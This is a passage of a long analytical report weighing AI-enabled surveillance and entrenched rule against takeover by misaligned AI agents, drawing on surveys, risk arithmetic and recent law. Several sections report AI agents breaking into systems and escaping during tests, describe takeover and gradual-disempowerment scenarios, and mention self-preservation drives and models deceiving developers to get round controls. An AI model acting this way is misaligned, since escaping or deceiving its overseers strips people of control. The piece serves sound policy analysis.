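AI could end this dependence through a series of decisions that each make sense. A shipping company lets software set its prices because a rival has done so. It later lets the software choose suppliers and approve investments, because it loses business while waiting for managers to decide. Young people stop training for jobs that AI will probably take, which makes the company even more reliant on AI. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, so businesses have less reason to produce what they want. Governments come to rely on taxes from AI companies and have less reason to listen to voters. These companies use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.

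Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably on benefits or investments but no longer decide what the economy is for. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities, which could end in human extinction. The economy could keep growing throughout in both outcomes, whereas Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario ends with power cuts and riots.

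Oil provides some evidence for the political part of the argument. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic, and one explanation is that their governments depend less on taxing citizens. Norway has remained democratic, but it had strong institutions before it found oil. Oil states still need human police and soldiers, whom AI might eventually replace.

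It is less clear who would end up with the power. If AI systems obey their owners, the result would look more like rule by a small elite. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI would do too much work, too fast, for anyone to oversee, and that owners who insisted on making their own decisions would lose to those who delegated. This is plausible for companies in a competitive market. But societies have often limited competition to protect people, for example by banning child labour, and voters could tax AI companies or reserve some decisions for humans while they still had the power. Countries that did this might fall behind those that didn't.

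Making each AI system loyal to its user would not solve the problem, since a loyal system would still help its user compete. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. People might also be slow to look for one, because in the milder version they could get richer every year while losing influence.

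## How the two risks can be ranked and what experts say

Two people could agree on everything surveillance software and AI agents can do and still rank the two risks in opposite orders. One might rank them by how likely each catastrophe is, and the other by how bad it would be or whether it has already begun.

### Criteria that give different rankings

Predictive systems rank first by harm already done. Governments have used lists and scores to detain and kill people, while the misaligned agents of 2026 broke into computer systems. Anyone who puts real victims before hypothetical ones will therefore worry more about surveillance. But past harm mainly helps predict more harm of the same kind. No regime has proved permanent and no AI agent has taken over a country, so past cases are weak evidence about how likely either risk is to become existential.

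Permanence puts agents first, because extinction is irreversible and an AI system in power would have no succession to survive.

Agents also look worse because they can act faster. Thousands of copies of an agent can work day and night, so people might have only days to notice an attempt to take power and stop it. A surveillance state usually takes years to build, which gives its opponents more time. However, a slow danger can be easier to ignore. Few people will protest against one more camera or database, and by the time the whole system alarms them, the people who would have organised the protests may be in prison.

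Which risk is more likely depends on how large a catastrophe has to be. Governments have imprisoned and killed millions of people using card indexes, so a regime that does the same with AI and later falls is probably more likely than a takeover by misaligned agents. Neither risk has a precedent at the existential level, and estimates differ enormously. Extinction seems worse because it would kill about eight billion people, but some philosophers and economists think unending oppression could be as bad or worse.

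Neglect, like tractability, concerns where extra effort would help rather than how large the risk is. The tenth person to work on a problem can usually achieve more than the ten-thousandth. Many journalists, lawyers and human rights groups already oppose surveillance, and the leading AI companies employ teams to study misalignment. Far fewer people seem to study how AI could make a regime permanent. A donor who cares most about neglect might therefore choose that narrower problem, even if they think misaligned agents are the larger risk.

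### A worked comparison

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that misaligned agents have a 3% chance of causing human extinction this century and that entrenched rule has a 10% chance of becoming worldwide. Let the badness of extinction be 1 and the badness of entrenched rule be s. The expected badness of each risk is its probability multiplied by its badness:

agents: 0.03 × 1 = 0.03

entrenched rule: 0.10 × s

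Entrenched rule is the larger risk if s, its badness relative to extinction, is more than 0.3. Two people who agree on both probabilities can therefore rank the risks differently. If one thinks entrenched rule would be half as bad as extinction, its expected harm is 0.05, which is more than the 0.03 for agents, so that person ranks it first. The other, who thinks it would be a tenth as bad, gets 0.01 and ranks agents first.

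The threshold depends on the probabilities. Carlsmith's range for power-seeking AI was about 1% to about 40%. If the probability of entrenched rule stays at 10%, a 1% risk from agents lowers the threshold to 0.1, and nearly everyone would rank oppression higher. A 40% risk raises the threshold to 4, so only someone who thought oppression more than four times as bad as extinction would rank it higher.

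The ranking also depends on what the 10% refers to. A forecaster may mean a worldwide dictatorship that looks permanent, although only one in five such regimes would last forever. The chance of permanent oppression is then 2%, and the chance of a regime that eventually falls is 8%. Even if permanent oppression is as bad as extinction, and temporary oppression is 5% as bad, the expected harm is 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.024, so agents now rank first.

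### When one catastrophe belongs to both risks

In this arithmetic, we assumed that every catastrophe belongs to only one of the two risks. But a dictator might use AI agents to run his police, and the agents might later take power from him. Suppose such cases make up 2 of the 10 percentage points for entrenched rule. If we count them as takeovers by misaligned agents, the risk from agents rises to 5%, the risk of entrenched rule falls to 8%, and the total stays at 13%.

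Changing only the label on some of the cases reverses the ranking for someone who thinks entrenched rule is half as bad as extinction or a takeover by agents. The score for entrenched rule falls from 0.05 to 0.04, and the score for agents rises from 0.03 to 0.05. A policy that kept the agents out of the police would prevent those catastrophes whichever label they had.

Reducing one risk can also increase the other. Research that makes agents obedient might cut the risk from misaligned agents from 3% to 1%, but raise the risk of entrenched rule from 10% to 12% because rulers could rely on the agents. If the two outcomes are equally bad, total expected badness stays the same. If entrenched rule is half as bad, the total falls from 0.08 to 0.07, a much smaller improvement than the fall from 3% to 1% would be on its own.

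The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that milder accounts of misalignment are hard to separate from other problems. People increasingly describe the danger as humanity losing control of its future, rather than AI killing everyone. Garfinkel replies that no generation has really had such control. Nobody decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that slavery would become common. People could end up with unusually little influence over their own lives even if AI systems did roughly what their users wanted. An estimate of the chance that humanity "loses control" may therefore include some cases of entrenched rule and gradual disempowerment, as well as takeovers by misaligned agents.

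### Whether unending oppression is as bad as extinction

The usual definition of existential catastrophe covers both extinction and unending oppression, but that doesn't make the two equally bad. In 2008 Caplan suggested that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

One way to make the dispute more precise is to give a good future a value of 100, extinction a value of 0, and a future under entrenched rule a value of v. The badness of entrenched rule relative to extinction is then:

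s = (100 − v) / 100

If an oppressed future keeps 80% of the value of a good one, s is 0.2. If it is worth nothing, s is 1. If it is so miserable that it is worse than nobody existing, v is negative and s is greater than 1. The threshold of 0.3 in the worked example corresponds to a v of 70.

The case for a high v starts from ordinary life under past dictatorships. Most people in the Soviet Union after Stalin had families, friends, jobs and books, and few would say it would have been better if none of them had been born. A worldwide regime of that kind would mean a terrible loss of freedom, but it would leave people much of what they value.

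The first of two main replies is that a permanent regime could be much crueller than the late Soviet Union. Caplan observed that totalitarian rulers used far more brutality than they needed to stay in power, because they also wanted to remake their subjects. A ruler with AI agents would also have less need to keep workers and soldiers fed and healthy.

The second reply is that the comparison should be with the best future humanity could achieve, not with life today. If free people would eventually cure most diseases and live far better than anyone does now, a world stuck at the level of East Germany might be worth only 5 out of 100, which is nearly as bad as extinction, even if everyone in it were glad to be alive. This argument depends on how good the future would otherwise be, which nobody knows.

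An experiment by Stefan Schubert and colleagues (2019) suggests that this assumption strongly affects how people judge extinction. Participants compared a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity with one that kills everyone. Fewer than a quarter thought that the step from 80% to everyone was worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80%. The share was about three-quarters among participants who read that humanity would otherwise go on to a very long and much better future. The study didn't cover oppression, but people's views about it would probably shift in a similar way.

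The ranking also depends on how one views people who do not yet exist. Someone who cares only about people alive now will usually find extinction much worse than dictatorship, because most of those people would survive under a dictatorship. Someone who thinks that being born into misery harms a person, but that never being born harms nobody, may find dictatorship worse. A sufficiently cruel regime would harm each new generation, whereas extinction would harm only the people alive when it happened.

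People living under such a regime could not know that it was permanent, so they could still hope for a revolt or a reforming successor. This is a good reason to try to survive under oppression rather than gamble everything on escaping it, and a reason for forecasters to count only the regimes that would never end. It does not show that unending oppression would be less bad.

### Published estimates

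Several people have given numerical estimates of one risk or the other, but they rarely mean the same thing by "catastrophe". Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and Caplan gave their own judgements. Ezra Karger and colleagues ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 that included both specialists and *superforecasters*, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The most recent figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a late-2025 survey of 272 experts on AI risk.

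| Source | Date of estimate | Outcome and period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan | 2008 | A worldwide totalitarian government that emerges within 1,000 years and lasts at least another 1,000 | 5% |
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within 100 years | 10% |
| Carlsmith | 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | More than 10% |
| Karger and colleagues | 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% (specialists), 0.38% (superforecasters) |
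| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment because humans cannot control AI, with no time limit | 10% (median) |
| Saeri and colleagues | 2025 | A catastrophe by 2030 from AI that pursues its own goals | About 17% (mean) |
| Saeri and colleagues | 2025 | A catastrophe by 2030 from AI-driven concentration of power | 18% (mean) |

The last two rows are not directly comparable with Ord's 10%, because Saeri and colleagues set a much lower bar for catastrophe. Theirs includes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, while Ord's estimate is for the loss of humanity's whole future.

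Caplan's 5% covers a thousand years, while Ord's 10% covers a century. If the danger were spread evenly, Caplan's figure would be about 0.5% per century. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25% if the world came under one government. He was writing long before language models could read everyone's messages, so his 5% is a poor guide to the risk today. It also includes regimes that last a thousand years and then fall, so not all of it is existential risk.

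Ord did not estimate the risk of permanent dystopia separately. That risk presumably belongs to his category of "other" human-caused risks, which he gave a 1 in 50 chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the next century. If so, he considered an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at least five times as likely as permanent dystopia. But he called the case for AI risk "the most speculative case for a major risk in this book", in a passage that bgarfinkel quotes.

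Garfinkel uses that remark to suggest why misaligned AI tops such lists. Suppose that people who first hear about several possible catastrophes give each a 10% chance. Careful study may lower the figure for climate change to a fraction of 1%, because researchers can draw on tested models and historical data. For misaligned AI they have had mostly analogies and abstract arguments, so study cannot lower the figure as far. Its high rank would then partly reflect how little anyone knows about it. Garfinkel does not think this makes the worry irrational, because a 10% risk that nobody can rule out still deserves more attention than a well-understood risk of 0.1%.

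Entrenched rule is also hard to analyse, since no data exist on whether a regime could last forever. If this difficulty alone explained high estimates, entrenched rule should have them too. Perhaps it has fewer high estimates because people are familiar with dictatorships and assume that future ones will end as past ones did.

The way a question is asked can greatly change people's estimates of AI risk. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which Karger and others asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways. Estimates were nearly a million times lower when the question came with the odds of other rare events. AI researchers have more practice with numbers, but the way a question is asked affects their answers too.

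### Surveys that asked about both risks

Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those they contacted. Of these, 1,345 rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 73% did so for "authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations". A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals are wrong was not among the top five.

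This doesn't mean that researchers considered authoritarian control more probable or more harmful than misaligned AI. A respondent could tick "substantial" because an outcome seemed likely and fairly bad, or because it seemed unlikely but horrifying, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the survey answers can't separate these reasons. The 73% is a share of respondents rather than a probability, so it can't be compared with a 10% chance of extinction.

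The researchers asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate in one group was a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause this. The median in a different group was a 10% chance that it would happen because humans could not control advanced AI. Losing control is only one way for AI advances to cause such an outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. It is also unclear whether rule by a human tyrant would count as disempowerment of the species, since a human would still be in charge.

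The survey is now mainly of historical interest because its respondents answered before AI agents could do long tasks. AI Impacts, which runs the survey series, says in its *FAQ* that it carried out another survey in 2024 and that the results are "coming soon".

The study by Saeri and colleagues is closer to a direct comparison. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. If governments and companies took no new measures, the experts' average estimate of the chance of the worst level was 18% for concentration of power and about 17% for AI that pursues its own goals. With practical, cost-effective measures, the estimates fell to 11% and 9%.

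These are effectively ties, since a one-point difference means little when the 95% confidence interval for concentration of power without new measures runs from 12% to 25%. Experts also rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the two averages come from partly different people. Some may have specialised in a risk because it already worried them. Saeri and colleagues add that specialists usually give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do.

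The scale involves an important moral judgement, because its worst level includes more than a million deaths, "authoritarian lock-in" and a "total surveillance state", as well as an existential threat to humanity. An expert could therefore assign the same number of points to a million deaths as to extinction. Saeri and colleagues accept that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. A survey with a threshold of 100 million deaths could produce a quite different ranking.

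"Concentration of power" also doesn't match entrenched rule exactly. Its description covers any group that gains power and resources through AI and shares the benefits unfairly, so it would include a company with a monopoly. Surveillance is in a separate category, along with disinformation and censorship. When all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% chose concentration of power and 22.1% chose the category that includes surveillance. Misaligned goals were not in the top five, but "dangerous capabilities", which 21.6% chose, includes harm by misaligned systems. Merging or splitting these categories could change their order.

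The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) draws on a broader group of leaders and experts, who rated many kinds of risk. Adverse outcomes of AI came 30th over the next two years but fifth over the next ten, the largest rise of any risk. This suggests that respondents expect AI to become much more dangerous, but the category combines effects on jobs, society and international security. In answers about 2026 itself, erosion of human rights or civic freedoms came seventh and adverse outcomes of AI eighth. These two categories overlap, since a state's use of AI to watch its critics could count as either.

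*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked more closely at what people in AI believe about agents. Field emailed 1,090 of them and received 111 responses. Among respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% also agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Beliefs tended to cluster. People who thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own were also more likely to think that we could simply turn it off. Others expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

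None of Field's nine statements mentions surveillance or authoritarian rule, so the survey cannot be used to rank the two risks. The first cluster's view is compatible with fear of entrenched rule, because a dictator would want a powerful tool that always obeys. Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety concepts, and that only 21% of respondents overall had heard of instrumental convergence. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, but people who find the arguments silly may also have little reason to learn about them.

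### What the disagreement is about

Disagreement over values would be hard to settle with more evidence. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find out how much of the dispute over existential risk is about values. They used language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast and split each argument into premises. They then paired 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones and looked for the premises on which each pair conflicted.

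The researchers were most interested in root disagreements, which would remain even if the others were settled. Of these, 40% were about causes, 26% were forecasts, 19% were about present facts and 11% were about values. Causes and forecasts were more common among these disagreements than in the arguments as a whole. Facts made up 39% of the premises, so both sides discussed them often but disagreed about them relatively little.

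The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, which would allow people to develop countermeasures. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves and thinks one failure could be final. Evidence about how quickly AI improves, or whether people can recover from its failures, should be relevant to this disagreement, but it may not persuade the people involved. Koçak and colleagues describe an earlier project in which experts with opposing views discussed AI risk for months and hardly moved closer to agreement.

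One podcast is a narrow sample, and its guests are not typical of the public or even of experts. The result also has limited bearing on how to rank the two risks, because LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe, not about whether oppression is as bad as extinction. The question about oppression depends much more on values. In the worked example, people could agree on every cause and forecast and still disagree about whether s is above 0.3.

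### Whether talk of extinction distracts from surveillance

According to Dave Troy Presents' *The Power of Predictions with Carissa Véliz*, Véliz argues that warnings about killer robots distract from AI's real danger, which is that it could make authoritarian rule possible. A 2023 *Nature* editorial made a similar complaint about AI's current harms in general, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts.

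The best direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how likely or serious various outcomes were. If the distraction claim were right, people who read about the existential threat should have become less worried about immediate harms.

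The extinction stories made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but had no consistent effect on how they saw immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read these stories rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. In the first experiment, by contrast, the extinction stories also made immediate harms seem slightly more plausible. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

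This is good evidence against the idea that a few frightening headlines make people forget AI's immediate harms. It is weaker evidence about surveillance, because the immediate harms that Hoes and Gilardi mention are biased decisions, misinformation and job losses. One reading session also cannot reproduce the effect of years of coverage. Critics are often more worried about institutions than about newspaper readers, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show what happens to political agendas, funding and regulation. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

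An effect on institutions is harder to demonstrate than critics sometimes suggest. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers one version of the claim, that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which draws attention away from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success attracted investment, and the rapid progress that followed made more people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did attract money, that would not show that anyone paid less attention to present harms. The paper finds more substance in the worry that technology executives could distract from harms their companies are causing by resisting regulation and offering to regulate themselves.

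Lawmakers can also attend to both risks. The European Union agreed on its AI Act in December 2023, when talk of extinction was near its peak. The law bans social scoring and some predictive policing, and it also regulates the most powerful general-purpose models. The bans might have been stronger without the talk of extinction, so this one law doesn't show that such talk did no harm.

People who worry about both risks generally say that concern for one supports concern for the other. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, makes this case and cites the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen study how present harms can worsen existential risks, and they see this work as a bridge between two fields that seem separate.

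This reply is more convincing about public concern than about budgets. People can become more worried about both risks at once, but if a foundation has $10 million to spend, any money it gives to misalignment research can't also go to groups that fight surveillance. A parliamentary committee with time for only one inquiry has the same problem. Talk of extinction could therefore divert an institution's money or time from surveillance even if the public stays just as worried about it. To measure this effect, researchers would have to follow grants and legislative hearings over several years and estimate what would have happened without the talk of extinction.

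In Véliz and Green, Véliz objects to using extinction as an argument for total surveillance. This objection is stronger because it does not depend on attention being limited. If a government accepted the argument for surveillance, fear of extinction would directly increase the risk of entrenched rule, even if everyone was paying close attention to both risks.

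## Which risk is easier to govern

Choosing which risk to work on depends on each risk's *tractability*, or how much a given effort would reduce it, as well as its size. Ball argues that the technology for pervasive surveillance already exists, so only policy and budgets now determine whether it happens. If he is right, a parliament could prevent it with rules that lawyers already know how to write. Nobody knows how to write a rule that gives an AI agent the right goals. But a rule against surveillance often has to restrain the government that enforces it, while a rule on agents mainly has to restrain a few companies.

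### European bans on scoring and crime prediction

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, prohibits nine practices, eight of them since February 2025 (European Commission, *AI Act*). They include social scoring, predicting that a particular person will commit a crime, and collecting images of faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases. Companies that break these bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

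The EU AI Act's ban on social scoring covers scores based on people's behaviour or personal traits, including traits predicted by software. According to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, a score is illegal if it leads to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life, or to treatment out of proportion to what the person did. A city could not use a score to ban people from trains for complaining about local officials. A bank can still refuse a loan to someone who has missed repayments, because the data and the decision both concern repaying debt.

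The ban on crime prediction applies only when software judges a person's risk of offending solely from a profile or personality traits. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that software outside the ban counts as high-risk, so it is legal but regulated. For example, police may not use software to rate a man as a likely burglar based only on his age, address and spending, but if a witness saw him at a burglary, a detective may use software to help assess the evidence. Forecasts of where burglaries will happen are also generally legal, because they are not about a particular person. A protest score might fall outside this ban too, since joining a peaceful protest is not a crime, although the ban on social scoring could apply if police punished people for a high score.

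The Act also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Even then, they normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority. Searching recordings afterwards is legal but regulated. The Act therefore restricts forecasting and live tracking most, although software is much better at working out who has already been somewhere.

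High-risk software has to meet standards for data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. The EU delayed them because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up regulators. The new date for software used in hiring, credit and law enforcement is December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). According to Legal 500, systems already in use by then will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply eventually. A police force that wants a scoring system therefore has a reason to buy it soon.

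Fines are also a weaker threat to a police force than to a company, because a police force has no turnover and the Act lets each country decide how far to fine its own public bodies.

### Court rulings on automated scores

European data-protection law generally forbids organisations from letting software alone make decisions that seriously affect people. Companies that sell scores used to argue that the bank or employer using the score made the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit-scoring company, argued this after a bank refused someone a loan. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

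Without this ruling, the company that produced a score and the one that acted on it could each have blamed the other. But the law allows automated decisions that a contract requires, that a person has explicitly agreed to, or that national law authorises with safeguards. A bank can also have an employee approve each refusal. This helps only if the employee has the time and authority to disagree, unlike the Israeli officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on a name.

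Courts can also stop a government from using a predictive system. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI, mostly in poor neighbourhoods, to combine records on work, taxes, housing, debts and benefits and flag people who might be committing fraud. It would not disclose how the risk model worked. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, because neither the public nor the court could check whether the system was fair. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

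The judges objected to the secrecy and weak safeguards rather than to the aim of detecting fraud with data. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a law, which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI", that lets groups of public agencies and companies pool data. A court can therefore end one system while the government still wants another. Still, a few campaign groups and individuals defeated a national scoring system using ordinary human-rights law, whereas a lawsuit could not change a misaligned agent's goals.

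### Data that American agencies can buy

Since the Supreme Court's 2018 ruling in *Carpenter v. United States*, American police have generally needed a warrant to make a phone company hand over a long record of someone's movements. Agencies can avoid this requirement by buying location records from *data brokers*, which collect personal data from apps and other sources and resell it. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) reports that such purchases are legal without a warrant. Don Bell of the Project on Government Oversight compared them to a police officer giving your landlord an envelope of cash to get into your apartment.

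Congress showed that it can restrict these sales in 2024, when it banned brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The House passed a bill that spring to stop American agencies from buying the same kind of data, but the Senate never voted on it. California has gone further than Congress in letting people delete their data. Since August 2026, registered brokers have had to process deletion requests that residents send through a single state website, so residents no longer have to contact hundreds of companies themselves.

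A second dispute concerns Section 702, a law under which American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant. The agencies also collect messages from Americans in contact with those foreigners, and can search those messages later. The law expired in June 2026, but court orders allow collection to continue until 17 March 2027. The director of national intelligence testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the amount collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* An expiry date is meant to make lawmakers reconsider a power, so it is not encouraging that collection continued almost unchanged after the law expired.

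In April the House voted 235 to 191 for a renewal with more internal checks, but the Senate refused to take it up. Some of the pressure to renew comes from Democrats. Jim Himes, who will chair the House Intelligence Committee from January, has urged Republicans to act before his party takes control. Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?* reports that another bill, which would require probable cause before federal police access private digital data, has been stuck in committee since April.

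Politicians have a selfish reason to limit surveillance, because their opponents may control it next. More than two dozen groups used this argument in a November letter to congressional leaders, which Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* quotes. They also warned that AI makes it cheaper to compile and analyse the data. In the November elections, voters in several cities chose to remove Flock's licence-plate cameras or to require public approval for new ones. Such resistance works while politicians expect to lose elections, but a ruler who has stopped holding elections doesn't have this reason for restraint.

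### Exemptions for national security

The most dangerous uses of prediction often fall outside these laws. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, even when a private company runs them (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). Verfassungsblog points out that the exemption fits badly with earlier rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, and that the line between national and public security is hard to draw. Police who watch a protest movement, for example, could describe their work as either. A future ruling might narrow the exemption, and other laws still apply in some cases.

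The same clause exempts AI agents that only the armed forces use. An agent that controls weapons or plans military operations could do far more damage than one that moves billing records, so the exemption leaves a gap in the rules for both risks.

Britain, which is no longer in the EU, has a similar problem. In November 2026 the campaign group Privacy International summarised a year of research on British intelligence agencies in *What are the dangers of Intelligence Agencies using AI tools for surveillance?* Freedom-of-information law does not cover these agencies, so the researchers relied on speeches by agency heads, evidence about the police, and reports from other countries. They concluded that the agencies probably use AI to combine personal data from many sources, map relationships, predict movements and pick targets. They also found broad national-security exemptions and large gaps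 in the Investigatory Powers Act, Britain's 2016 surveillance law.

Privacy International argues that the agencies may be moving from investigating known threats to searching everyone's data for possible ones. This is mostly inference, and the group campaigns against surveillance, so its argument is better evidence of how little outsiders can find out than of what the agencies do. If a specialist organisation still has to guess after a year's work, a person whom the software has wrongly flagged has little chance of discovering it.

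### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

When the law permits surveillance, a company that supplies the technology may still refuse to help. Anthropic tried this in 2026. Its contracts with national-security customers ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing in war without human control. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the appeal court's opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

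President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* describes as historically reserved for foreign adversaries. The label let the government exclude Claude from contractors' military work as well as from Hegseth's own department. Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which disagreed.

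In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She wrote that the Defense Department could choose any AI supplier but that its broader measures were "illegal and baseless", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. She found that officials had wanted to punish the company for its public criticism. The evidence included Hegseth's proposal to force Anthropic to supply its technology, which he made only days before he labelled the company a risk.

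On 25 September a federal appeal court in Washington ruled two to one for the government under the other law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority thought Anthropic's ability to train and update the model was enough to create a risk of manipulation, even without malicious intent. The majority also attributed the label to the failed negotiations rather than the company's criticism. Business Today's *DC appeals court Pentagon blacklist against AI startup Anthropic. What it means?* reports that the dissenting judge saw no legitimate concern that Anthropic would manipulate its technology in a way that threatened security.

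Claude therefore remains barred from Defense Department work, although civilian agencies can use it. Anthropic asked the full appeal court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

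The two sides may disagree less about surveillance than their conflict suggests. A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). But agencies can legally buy location data on millions of Americans. If an AI system used those data to build a file on each person, many people would call the result mass surveillance, while a government lawyer might call it a lawful use. A contract that allows every lawful use would not protect people from surveillance that the law permits.

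The Pentagon's principle is also reasonable in itself, because elected leaders answer to voters for military decisions and Anthropic's executives do not. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that supported Anthropic in court, agrees that private companies should not settle such questions. Its *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) blames Congress for leaving people's privacy to closed-door negotiations between the military and an AI company. Judge Lin's ruling does not change this, because it protects a company that criticises the government but leaves open whether a company's limits on how customers use its technology are protected speech. The government can also still buy from a more willing supplier.

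### Laws for the developers of advanced models

The laws on agents mostly apply to the companies that develop the underlying models. Since August 2025, the AI Act has imposed duties on developers of *general-purpose models*, which can do many kinds of task. The strictest duties apply to models that pose systemic risks, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations does so. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Systemic risks include AI acting outside human control, harmful manipulation and threats to basic rights, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), so the same duties are relevant to both kinds of risk compared here.

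Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The summer's break-ins are the first serious test of these powers. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October and received replies on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expect formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies.

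The Act may not apply, because it exempts some research before a product reaches the market and the break-ins happened during tests. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model gets out and affects the European market. Under that reading, a developer has no duty to contain a model until it has already escaped. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the break-ins could instead count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That reading would be much more useful for preventing a takeover, since a dangerous model could escape before anyone sold it.

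California's law on the most advanced models took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. But its definition of an incident is narrow and may leave out break-ins that regulators would want to know about. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. A break-in by a model that hurts nobody may count only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

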